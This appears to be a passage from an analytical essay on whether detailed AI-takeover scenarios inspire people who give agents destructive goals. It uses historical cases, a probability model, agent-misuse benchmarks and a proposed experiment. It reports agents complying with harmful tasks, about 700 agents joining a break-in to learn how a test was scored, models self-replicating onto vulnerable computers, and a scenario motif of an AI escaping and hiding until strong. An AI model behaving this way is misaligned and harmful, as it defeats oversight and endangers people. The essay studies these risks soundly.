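Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, carried *The Turner Diaries* in his pack in the army and later sold it at gun shows. Police found highlighted photocopies of its pages in his car. The novel's hero also bombs a federal building, and Berger finds that McVeigh and his accomplice followed the fictional attack closely, though they also used other sources. So the book supplied part of the method and very probably the kind of target, and evidence of influence is rarely much stronger.

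McVeigh's motive is less clear. He was outraged by the siege at Waco, Texas, where 76 people died when the FBI stormed a religious group's compound, and he carried out his attack on the second anniversary of those deaths. Pierce argued that Waco, not his book, had inspired the bombing, although he had an obvious interest in saying so. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it includes the novel's practical advice but not any hatred stirred up by its false picture of a Jewish conspiracy.

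David Copeland, who killed three people with bombs in London in 1999, seems to have treated the novel as a timetable. He told police that he had wanted to start a race war and that anyone who had read the novel knew there would be an uprising in 2000. Someone could misread an AI scenario that gives dates in the same way. But a text that gives attackers ideas can also help police work out what to look for. The FBI had been watching the novel's dates, and in 1991 one of its agents warned in a memo that they were approaching and that earlier readers had copied crimes from the book.

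Berger warns that the novel's fame distorts the record. After 1995, reporters knew to look for it, so they probably noticed its influence more often than that of other books. Many smaller hate crimes got very little scrutiny.

Berger's comparison of *The Turner Diaries* with similar novels is the most useful part of his work for thinking about AI scenarios. Americans had been writing political novels about a coming disaster since before the Civil War, and several were better written and more carefully argued than Pierce's. The early ones about Southern secession used real politicians as characters and tried to trace a credible path to the break. Their forecasts were wrong, and people lost interest once secession had happened. *Serpent's Walk*, which Pierce's organisation published in 1991, is far more sophisticated and even includes an artificial intelligence with a holographic body, but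 it had much less influence than *The Turner Diaries*. Berger thinks Pierce's novel lasted because its story is simple, its ideology is vague enough for any racist to fill in, and it repeatedly shames people who talk but don't act.

Practical instructions appear to have helped readers act, while careful political forecasting did not. *The John Franklin Letters*, which Pierce named as his most important model, gave practical advice to readers who wanted to imitate its hero. Some of them formed a short-lived paramilitary group named after the one in the book. Pierce's novel also gives practical advice.

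*AI 2027* and the Sable story are full of forecasting and reasoning, and contain very little a reader could use as instructions. If AI scenarios affect readers the way these novels do, the detail that makes them persuasive to experts may also make them less likely to inspire imitators.

### The warnings that al-Qaeda heard

The best evidence for an attention hazard comes from a second-hand al-Qaeda computer. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter covering the war in Afghanistan in 2001, paid $1,100 for a desktop and a laptop to replace his smashed laptop, and both turned out to have belonged to al-Qaeda (ArtsJournal, 2004). The seller said they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, the group's military chief. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* cites the *Journal*'s report that American officials had confirmed the files were authentic.

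One of the files was an April 1999 message about biological weapons, sent to Atif by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes it from Cullison's 2004 article in *The Atlantic*. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its frequent worries about how easy they were to make.

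This is unusually direct because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and said where the idea had come from. One possible source is a television interview in November 1997, in which the American defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar to illustrate the danger of anthrax. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, a photograph of Cohen with the bag was allegedly found in Afghanistan.

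Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, say that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda's programme. They also give an older example, in which Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol and Japan took this as a sign that such weapons were useful and began to develop its own.

"Prompted" may be too strong for al-Qaeda. Osama bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, so the group already had a motive when al-Zawahiri wrote his message. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced its interest further back, to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Both accounts could be right if the attack interested al-Qaeda in unconventional weapons generally and the warnings pointed it towards biological ones.

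The warnings gave al-Qaeda little besides a direction. Al-Zawahiri was also reading a book on the subject and following up its references, but he thought finding a specialist would be quicker. The programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and the first scientist it recruited failed to get what he needed. The warnings may even have wasted the group's time, because officials who tell the public that a weapon is easy to make can lead an enemy to pursue one that is very hard to make. It would be foolish to count on such luck again.

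Detailed takeover scenarios resemble these warnings more than they resemble Pierce's novel, since their authors mostly publish them to alarm people into taking precautions. Lewis and colleagues argue that the risk of such publicity depends on who might misuse it. A few sophisticated enemies will probably think of an easy idea themselves, so defenders may as well discuss it openly. But publicising even an easy idea can be risky when there are many unsophisticated enemies who might never think of it.

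The people behind provocation projects look more like unsophisticated actors than sophisticated ones, which is a reason for caution. But telling an agent to destroy humanity was so obvious that someone had filmed an attempt within a week of Auto-GPT's release. A warning can add attention only if people might otherwise have missed the possibility.

### Aum Shinrikyo and *Foundation*

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, drew some of its beliefs from science fiction. Its guru combined them with New Age thinking and ancient rituals, as the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton describes in *Destroying the World to Save It*.

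The connection with Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels is more specific but less secure. In the novels, a mathematician foresees the fall of a galactic empire and sets up a community of scientists to shorten the dark age that will follow. Journalists reported that Hideo Murai, the cult's head of science, had described the series as a blueprint for its long-term plans. Murai was stabbed to death about a month after the subway attack, so nobody could ask him what he meant.

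If the report is accurate, the cult took from Asimov a flattering picture of itself as an elite that would outlive the collapse of civilisation. In Bostrom's terms this is a template. It might help explain why the cult recruited scientists, but it can't explain the attack, because Asimov's scientists are trying to preserve civilisation and the novels wouldn't help anyone choose a target or make a nerve agent.

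Influential commentators also blamed manga, Japanese comics, for giving the cult's members a taste for the apocalypse. It is easier to show that the attack influenced manga, because comics published after 1995 borrowed heavily from it. Asimov and manga both had a great many peaceful readers, so some cult members' enjoyment of them explains very little.

There are better ways to find out where violent people get their ideas than comparing texts. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with the cult's former leaders to study how it developed its weapons. Nobody has done anything similar with ChaosGPT's maker, and a single honest conversation might tell us more than any such comparison.

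### Where the comparison fails

All three cases involve people who meant to kill. Aum and al-Qaeda had money, members and a chain of command, and even McVeigh had an accomplice and a wide circle of sympathisers, while ChaosGPT's maker seems to have had only a YouTube channel. A text can help determined, organised people much more than someone who wants an audience, so the risk from provocation projects is probably lower than these cases suggest.

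Of the three sources, only *The Turner Diaries* offers much evidence of what happens when people read a detailed plan, since the American officials gave warnings and Asimov wrote about a galactic empire. The novel's plan failed. McVeigh probably hoped to start the uprising it describes, but many in the movement he hoped to inspire were appalled, and within two years the movement had nearly collapsed.

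The novel also has a human hero whom readers can imagine being. The main character in the Sable story is a machine, so a hostile reader could root for it but would find it hard to imitate. Pierce urged his readers to act out his story, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want theirs to help prevent the events they describe.

These cases are also a biased sample, because they are famous for the harm that followed. Pierce claimed that his novel had sold 185,000 copies by 1995, a figure nobody could verify. Even if a hundred of its readers had become killers, that would be one for every 1,850 copies. No table of such cases includes the readers who did nothing or the people who took a warning seriously and fixed something.

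The AI case is more worrying because al-Zawahiri had to look for a specialist, while someone with a capable AI agent may have less need of one. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can become more hazardous as the technology needed to use it gets cheaper. A scenario that was harmless when it was published could therefore become less so.

### Has a takeover scenario given anyone ideas yet?

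No provocation project since 2025 is known to cite *AI 2027*, the Sable story or any similar text. This is weak evidence that these texts had no influence, because most of the makers are anonymous and don't cite anything, including the films they obviously borrowed from. In one case the project came first, and *Personality Self-Replicators* was written after MoltBunker caught the writer's attention.

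Public remarks by people who write takeover scenarios about whether their work could give readers ideas are also hard to find, perhaps because the villain in most scenarios is a machine. The concern is more pressing when a scenario shows a person using AI to stage a coup, because an ambitious reader could identify with the main character, but the writers of those scenarios don't seem to have said much about it either.

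Bostrom comes closest to making this case. *Information Hazards* contains a short takeover scenario in which people confine a superintelligence to a text interface and it talks or hacks its way out, gets people to act for it and develops new technologies. Elsewhere, Bostrom admits that studying existential risks, those that could end humanity or ruin its future, might do more harm than good, since anyone who has a good idea will be tempted to share it. He adds that "one likes to believe" such work reduces the risks on balance, and his wording suggests he knew this was more a hope than an argument.

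He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it didn't exist, because information does so much good. He also warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, as the history of Pierce's novel shows. After the Oklahoma City bombing, a New York publisher gave it its first mainstream edition, with "MANY WOULD LIKE IT BANNED" on the cover.

Writers can also keep the dates, reasoning and warning signs in a takeover scenario and leave out any technique that a reader could use. The three detailed scenarios already come close to this, whether or not their writers had human imitators in mind.

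## Whether such projects lack a plan or the ability to carry one out

A detailed scenario might help a project like ChaosGPT if the project mainly lacks a plan, but not if its agent can't do anything dangerous. ChaosGPT doesn't show which problem stops such projects, because it had both. Its plan went no further than reading about a bomb, and its agent could not have carried out a better one.

Today's agents are far more capable, so the balance between the two problems may have changed.

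### When a better plan would matter

Suppose many people give agents the same destructive goal. The number of successes we should expect is

attempts × chance of an adequate plan × chance of carrying it out.

An adequate plan is one that would reach the goal if every step worked. The last term is the chance that every step does work, so it accounts for anything that can go wrong after the planning, from a software bug to a refusal by the model. A text's marginal contribution is how much it changes the expected number of successes.

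A text might supply a motive or draw attention to a possibility, and so lead more people to try to use AI agents to destroy humanity. It could also give them a plan, or a method that would make them better able to carry one out.

The table uses invented figures to show what happens in 1,000 attempts when a text improves the plans. The last column shows the effect of a different text, which doesn't change the plans but inspires 100 more attempts.

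| Kind of agent | Chance of an adequate plan | Chance of carrying it out | Expected successes | Gain from better plans | Gain from 100 more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 → 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Can act but plans badly | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Can act and plans well | 0.900 → 0.901 | 0.01 | 9.00 → 9.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

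Almost all of the weak agent's attempts fail regardless of the plan. The text doubles the expected number of successes, but only from one to two in every 100 million attempts.

Detail matters most when the agent can act but plans badly. In that case, the same doubling adds one success in every 10,000 attempts. A text that only inspired more attempts would have to double their number to do as much harm.

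A text can do little to improve the plans of an agent that already plans well. Nine in ten of the agent's plans are already adequate, so over ten attempts, a text that made every plan adequate could raise the expected successes only from 9 to 10. Inspiring more attempts matters much more here, because their number has no such ceiling. Two more attempts would add more expected successes than the better plans would, and a hundred more would add ninety times as many. A silly film that gave two people the idea could therefore do more harm than a careful forecast that slightly improved everybody's planning.

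The calculation treats planning and acting as separate abilities, but a better model will usually be better at both, so agents may not spend long in the middle row. It also treats all attempts alike, although people who would read a long forecast may be more skilled or more cautious than those who wouldn't.

It also leaves out defenders. Suppose a text inspires 100 more attempts with the agent that plans well, but also leads companies to take precautions that cut the chance of carrying out a plan from 0.01 to 0.009. The expected number of successes then falls from 9.00 to 8.91. People who write detailed scenarios hope for an effect like this, which can make a text's marginal contribution negative.

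### Where today's agents fall

An agent can be weak at one goal and strong at another. Nobody has yet shown that any agent a hobbyist can use is more than weak at killing everyone. Detailed takeover scenarios do little to help such an agent, because their plans depend on the AI being cleverer than everyone who might stop it. A person who copied the Sable story into a persona file would be giving the agent a plan that it isn't clever enough to follow.

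Agents have become much better since 2023 at smaller tasks, such as breaking into computers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents joined a break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, mainly to find out how a cybersecurity test they were taking was scored. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues told models to copy an AI system onto deliberately vulnerable computers. The best model succeeded in 81 percent of the runs it didn't refuse, compared with 6 percent for a model released nine months earlier. Neither case involved an order to destroy humanity.

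The Hugging Face agents worked out their own plan, so little of it could have come from anything a person had read. That puts them near the bottom row of the table, at least for break-ins. But a prankster could not have used the same agents, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Few hobbyists could run hundreds of agents at once either.

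The self-replication result also needs some qualification, because each target had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed out that large models take up hundreds of gigabytes, so copying one across a monitored network would probably attract attention. They worried more about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary attacks.

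Publicly available models are also good planners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. An agent that can organise work like this has little need of fiction to learn how to divide a goal into steps.

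The evidence is less clear for ChaosGPT's most practical goal, manipulating people through social media. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version of the same model describes a test in which a variant without safeguards ran an influence campaign and scored in a range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. But the campaign targeted simulated people, and Anthropic called the result inconclusive. A simulated audience may be easier to win over than real people, who mostly made fun of ChaosGPT.

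More worryingly, Anthropic also thinks, with some uncertainty, that the model could give real help to somebody with basic technical training who wanted to make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, according to the system card. The company blocks such help in the version anyone can use and relaxes the safeguards only for people and organisations it has vetted. What a hostile user can achieve towards a goal like this therefore depends heavily on whether the safeguards hold.

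### What agents do when someone asks for harm

Refusals reduce the last term of the calculation, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If an agent would otherwise succeed once in 100 attempts, a model that refuses three in four requests cuts this to once in 400, provided anyone who is refused doesn't try again or switch to another model.

In 2023 there were only a few examples to go on, such as ChaosGPT, whose main model complied while its helper refused. Researchers have since tested agents on hundreds of harmful tasks. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), the first widely used set, has ten openly malicious tasks in each of 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and terrorism, and four versions of each task. The agent has to use several simulated tools in a sensible order. Each task also has a harmless counterpart, to show whether an agent that fails is unwilling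 to do the task or unable to.

*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones, again with simulated tools. The tasks varied in length and in how obvious their purpose was.

*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real phones and commercial apps. The agents received 50 tasks in plain language, with no attempt to get round their safety training. A person had to approve every action and blocked any final step that would have done harm, such as sending an abusive message.

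The table gives the share of harmful tasks that some of the models refused when asked directly. Anyone can download the open-weight models and run them on their own computers, while the others run on a company's servers.

| Test | Models on company servers | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | GPT-4o 48.9%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 78.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2% | Mistral Large 2 1.1%, Llama 3.1 405B 88.3% |
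| Ma and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro 39.5%, GPT-5 77.9% | Qwen3-32B 16.0%, DeepSeek-V3.1 56.5%, Qwen3-235B-Instruct 74.4% |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro 14%, Seed-2.0-Pro 20%, GPT-5.4 76% | Two phone agents, both 0% |

The tasks changed along with the models, so the table can't be read as a history, even though Google's Gemini models seem to get steadily worse. Sun and colleagues based their tasks on Chinese laws and regulations, and some look like ordinary use of an app. About 12 percent of the original cases fall into a category that includes showing off wealth and arguing against marriage. A model that agrees to help with those isn't necessarily unsafe.

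The phone tests help show what stops an agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7 of the 50 tasks and completed the other 43. Seed-2.0-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, refused 10 and failed at only one of the other 40. So on short phone tasks, these two agents had both a plan and the ability to carry it out, and refusal was almost the only thing that stopped them. GPT-5.4, by contrast, refused 38 tasks and completed only 3 of the remaining 12.

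Agents can also act on instructions they recognise as harmful. One of the open-weight phone agents recognised 68.8 percent of the harmful instructions when asked to judge them, yet went ahead with almost all of them when asked to act. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of other tests, reports that in one set of 275 professional tasks, most models behaved unsafely about half the time or more, although they understood what was unsafe.

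Some apparent refusals may be failures. Ma and colleagues found that several models seemed safer on the longest tasks than on the shortest. They concluded that the agents had been unable to plan the work, and that this inability looked like refusal. If they are right, some of this apparent safety will disappear as agents get better at planning.

A second version of the test bears directly on detailed texts, because the researchers told the agent which tool to use at each step and left it only to fill in the details. All eight models refused more often than in the first version, perhaps because an agent busy planning gives less attention to what the plan is for. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose from 39.5 to 78.1 percent.

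Gemini 2.5 Pro went along with about 61 percent of the harmful tasks when it had to choose the tools and 22 percent when the tools were listed for it. If a written plan reduced compliance as much, it would have to be almost three times as likely to be adequate as the model's own plan to give the same overall chance of success. A list of tools is very different from a story, though, and nobody seems to have tried this with a takeover scenario.

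Most of these tests leave out the request given to ChaosGPT. Ending humanity is not among the 11 categories in the 2024 test or the six in the phone study. *Can LLMs Threaten Human Survival?* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) got ten models to produce text that threatened humanity, but only by bypassing their safeguards, so its results don't show how a model responds when somebody asks directly.

The newest evidence comes largely from companies testing their own models. Anthropic reports that the September 2026 model refuses malicious coding and computer tasks about as often as other recent Claude models, but is somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse than one of them, Opus 5. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but turns away more legitimate ones. Companies have to balance blocking misuse against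 helping legitimate users, which is one reason to doubt that refusal rates will keep rising.

### What open weights change

Open-weight models don't always refuse less than closed ones. Llama 3.1 405B refused more than any other model in the 2024 test, and a year later Qwen3-235B-Instruct came close to GPT-5 without refusing any harmless tasks. The two phone agents that never refused were specialised for operating apps, and their developers may have paid little attention to misuse.

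The bigger difference is who controls the model. No company can cut off a person who runs an open-weight model, and that person also controls its standing instructions and what happens to its output. An open-weight model's refusal rate is therefore useful for predicting what happens on a casual prankster's first try, but much less useful for predicting what a determined person could get the model to do.

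Refusals can also change how two models compare. In the self-replication tests, GPT-5.4 and one open-weight model each succeeded in a third of the runs they didn't refuse. But GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, while the open-weight model refused 11 of 59. If we count refusals as failures, GPT-5.4 succeeded 15 percent of the time and the open-weight model 27 percent. The set-ups differed somewhat, so the exact gap isn't important, but a person choosing a model for a hostile purpose would care more about the success rates that include refusals.

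Open weights also affect the number of attempts. One of the phone agents, running on a single consumer graphics card, averaged 58 seconds per task, while a person took 78 seconds. Someone with such an agent could repeat an attempt all day for almost no money. That person could account for most of the 1,000 attempts in the calculation, so a text that inspired only a few people might still add many attempts.

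This makes the bottom row of the table the most worrying for petty harms such as harassment and fraud. The plan for sending someone an insult is obvious, the agent can carry it out, and some models won't refuse. A detailed account of how an AI could take over the world doesn't make such harms any easier to commit, so the risk depends on how many people want to commit them.

### What information adds for a novice

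The figures in the calculation were invented because no one has measured what a takeover story adds to anyone's plans. Researchers have measured something similar in biology, where they worry that language models could help untrained people do dangerous work. They randomly split novices into two groups, give only one group access to the models, and call the difference in results uplift.

Earlier studies, including two from 2024, mostly tested how well people could plan on paper or find information. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone through five tasks. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from three companies, with the usual misuse filters switched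 off. The other 76 could not use language models. The judges did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure. Because so few people finished, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

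The models helped more with getting started. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the group with language models. But both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, perhaps because manual skills are hard to learn from text.

The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them. That figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a factor of roughly 3.4. The exception was a test that required long answers, where novices with the models scored slightly lower than those without (0.534 against 0.582).

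The two trials differ in many ways, but together they suggest that information improves people's answers much more than their practical abilities. In the calculation, a source that triples the chance of an adequate plan may barely raise the chance of carrying it out.

Both results will date quickly. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic's more worrying judgement about weapons concerns a model released more than a year later. If a language model raised a novice's success by a factor of only about 1.4 in 2025, a takeover story would probably have raised it less, since a story can't answer questions or correct a reader's mistakes.

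However, the trials could not measure whether a text inspires more people to try. The researchers recruited the participants and told them what to achieve, so the number of people trying was fixed from the start.

### A similar test for stories

Researchers could adapt this design to find out whether detailed scenarios help people plan. They would randomly assign volunteers to read nothing, synopses of films about hostile machines, or a detailed takeover scenario. Both reading groups should read for the same time, say half an hour, so that any difference between them comes from the detail and not from thinking about the subject for longer.

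Everyone would then write instructions for an agent in a harmless simulated world, such as an invented island with six towns, where the agent can trade, make promises, form alliances and vote. Taking over would mean gaining control of all six town councils. The rules should be artificial enough that a winning plan would be useless anywhere else.

Before planning begins, the volunteers could choose their agent's goal from a list that includes getting rich, ending a famine and taking over. Any increase in the number who choose takeover after reading about machines that take over would be a rough measure of how much the reading inspired that choice. The researchers would then give everyone the takeover goal so that they could compare the plans fairly.

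Someone other than the judges would first remove names such as Skynet or OpenBrain from the plans, because they could reveal which group a writer was in. Judges who knew the rules of the island, but not what each volunteer had read, would then decide whether each plan was adequate. The same agents would try to carry out every plan many times. This would give separate estimates of the second and third terms of the calculation.

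The researchers should use at least three agents: one that can barely act, one that acts well but plans badly, and one that does both well. If the calculation is right, the volunteers' plans should make the most difference with the second agent. The strongest agent should also try the task with only the goal, as Auto-GPT did. If it does just as well without a human plan, what the volunteers have read can't matter much, except to their choice of goal.

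The test would need a lot of people if good plans are rare. Suppose 10 percent of the film group and 20 percent of the scenario group write an adequate plan. The researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. If the true figures were 1 and 2 percent, as in the middle row of the table, they would need about 2,300 in each group. They could manage with fewer people by making the island easier, or by scoring the plans on a scale instead of passing or failing them. The laboratory trial had the same problem because only a handful of its participants finished.

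The idea of hiding until strong, which comes from the detailed scenarios, would be particularly easy to trace. The judges could count how many plans have the agent announce itself, as ChaosGPT did, and how many have it wait. If readers of the scenario chose to wait much more often than readers of the synopses, and their agents won more often as a result, that would be direct evidence that a detailed text can improve a plan without containing any usable technique.

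Volunteers playing a game are a poor substitute for people who want to do harm, and half an hour's reading can't reproduce the effect of a book that somebody has carried around for years, as Timothy McVeigh did with *The Turner Diaries*. But the test would be safe, and a volunteer could finish it in an afternoon, whereas participants in the laboratory trial had 39 four-hour sessions.
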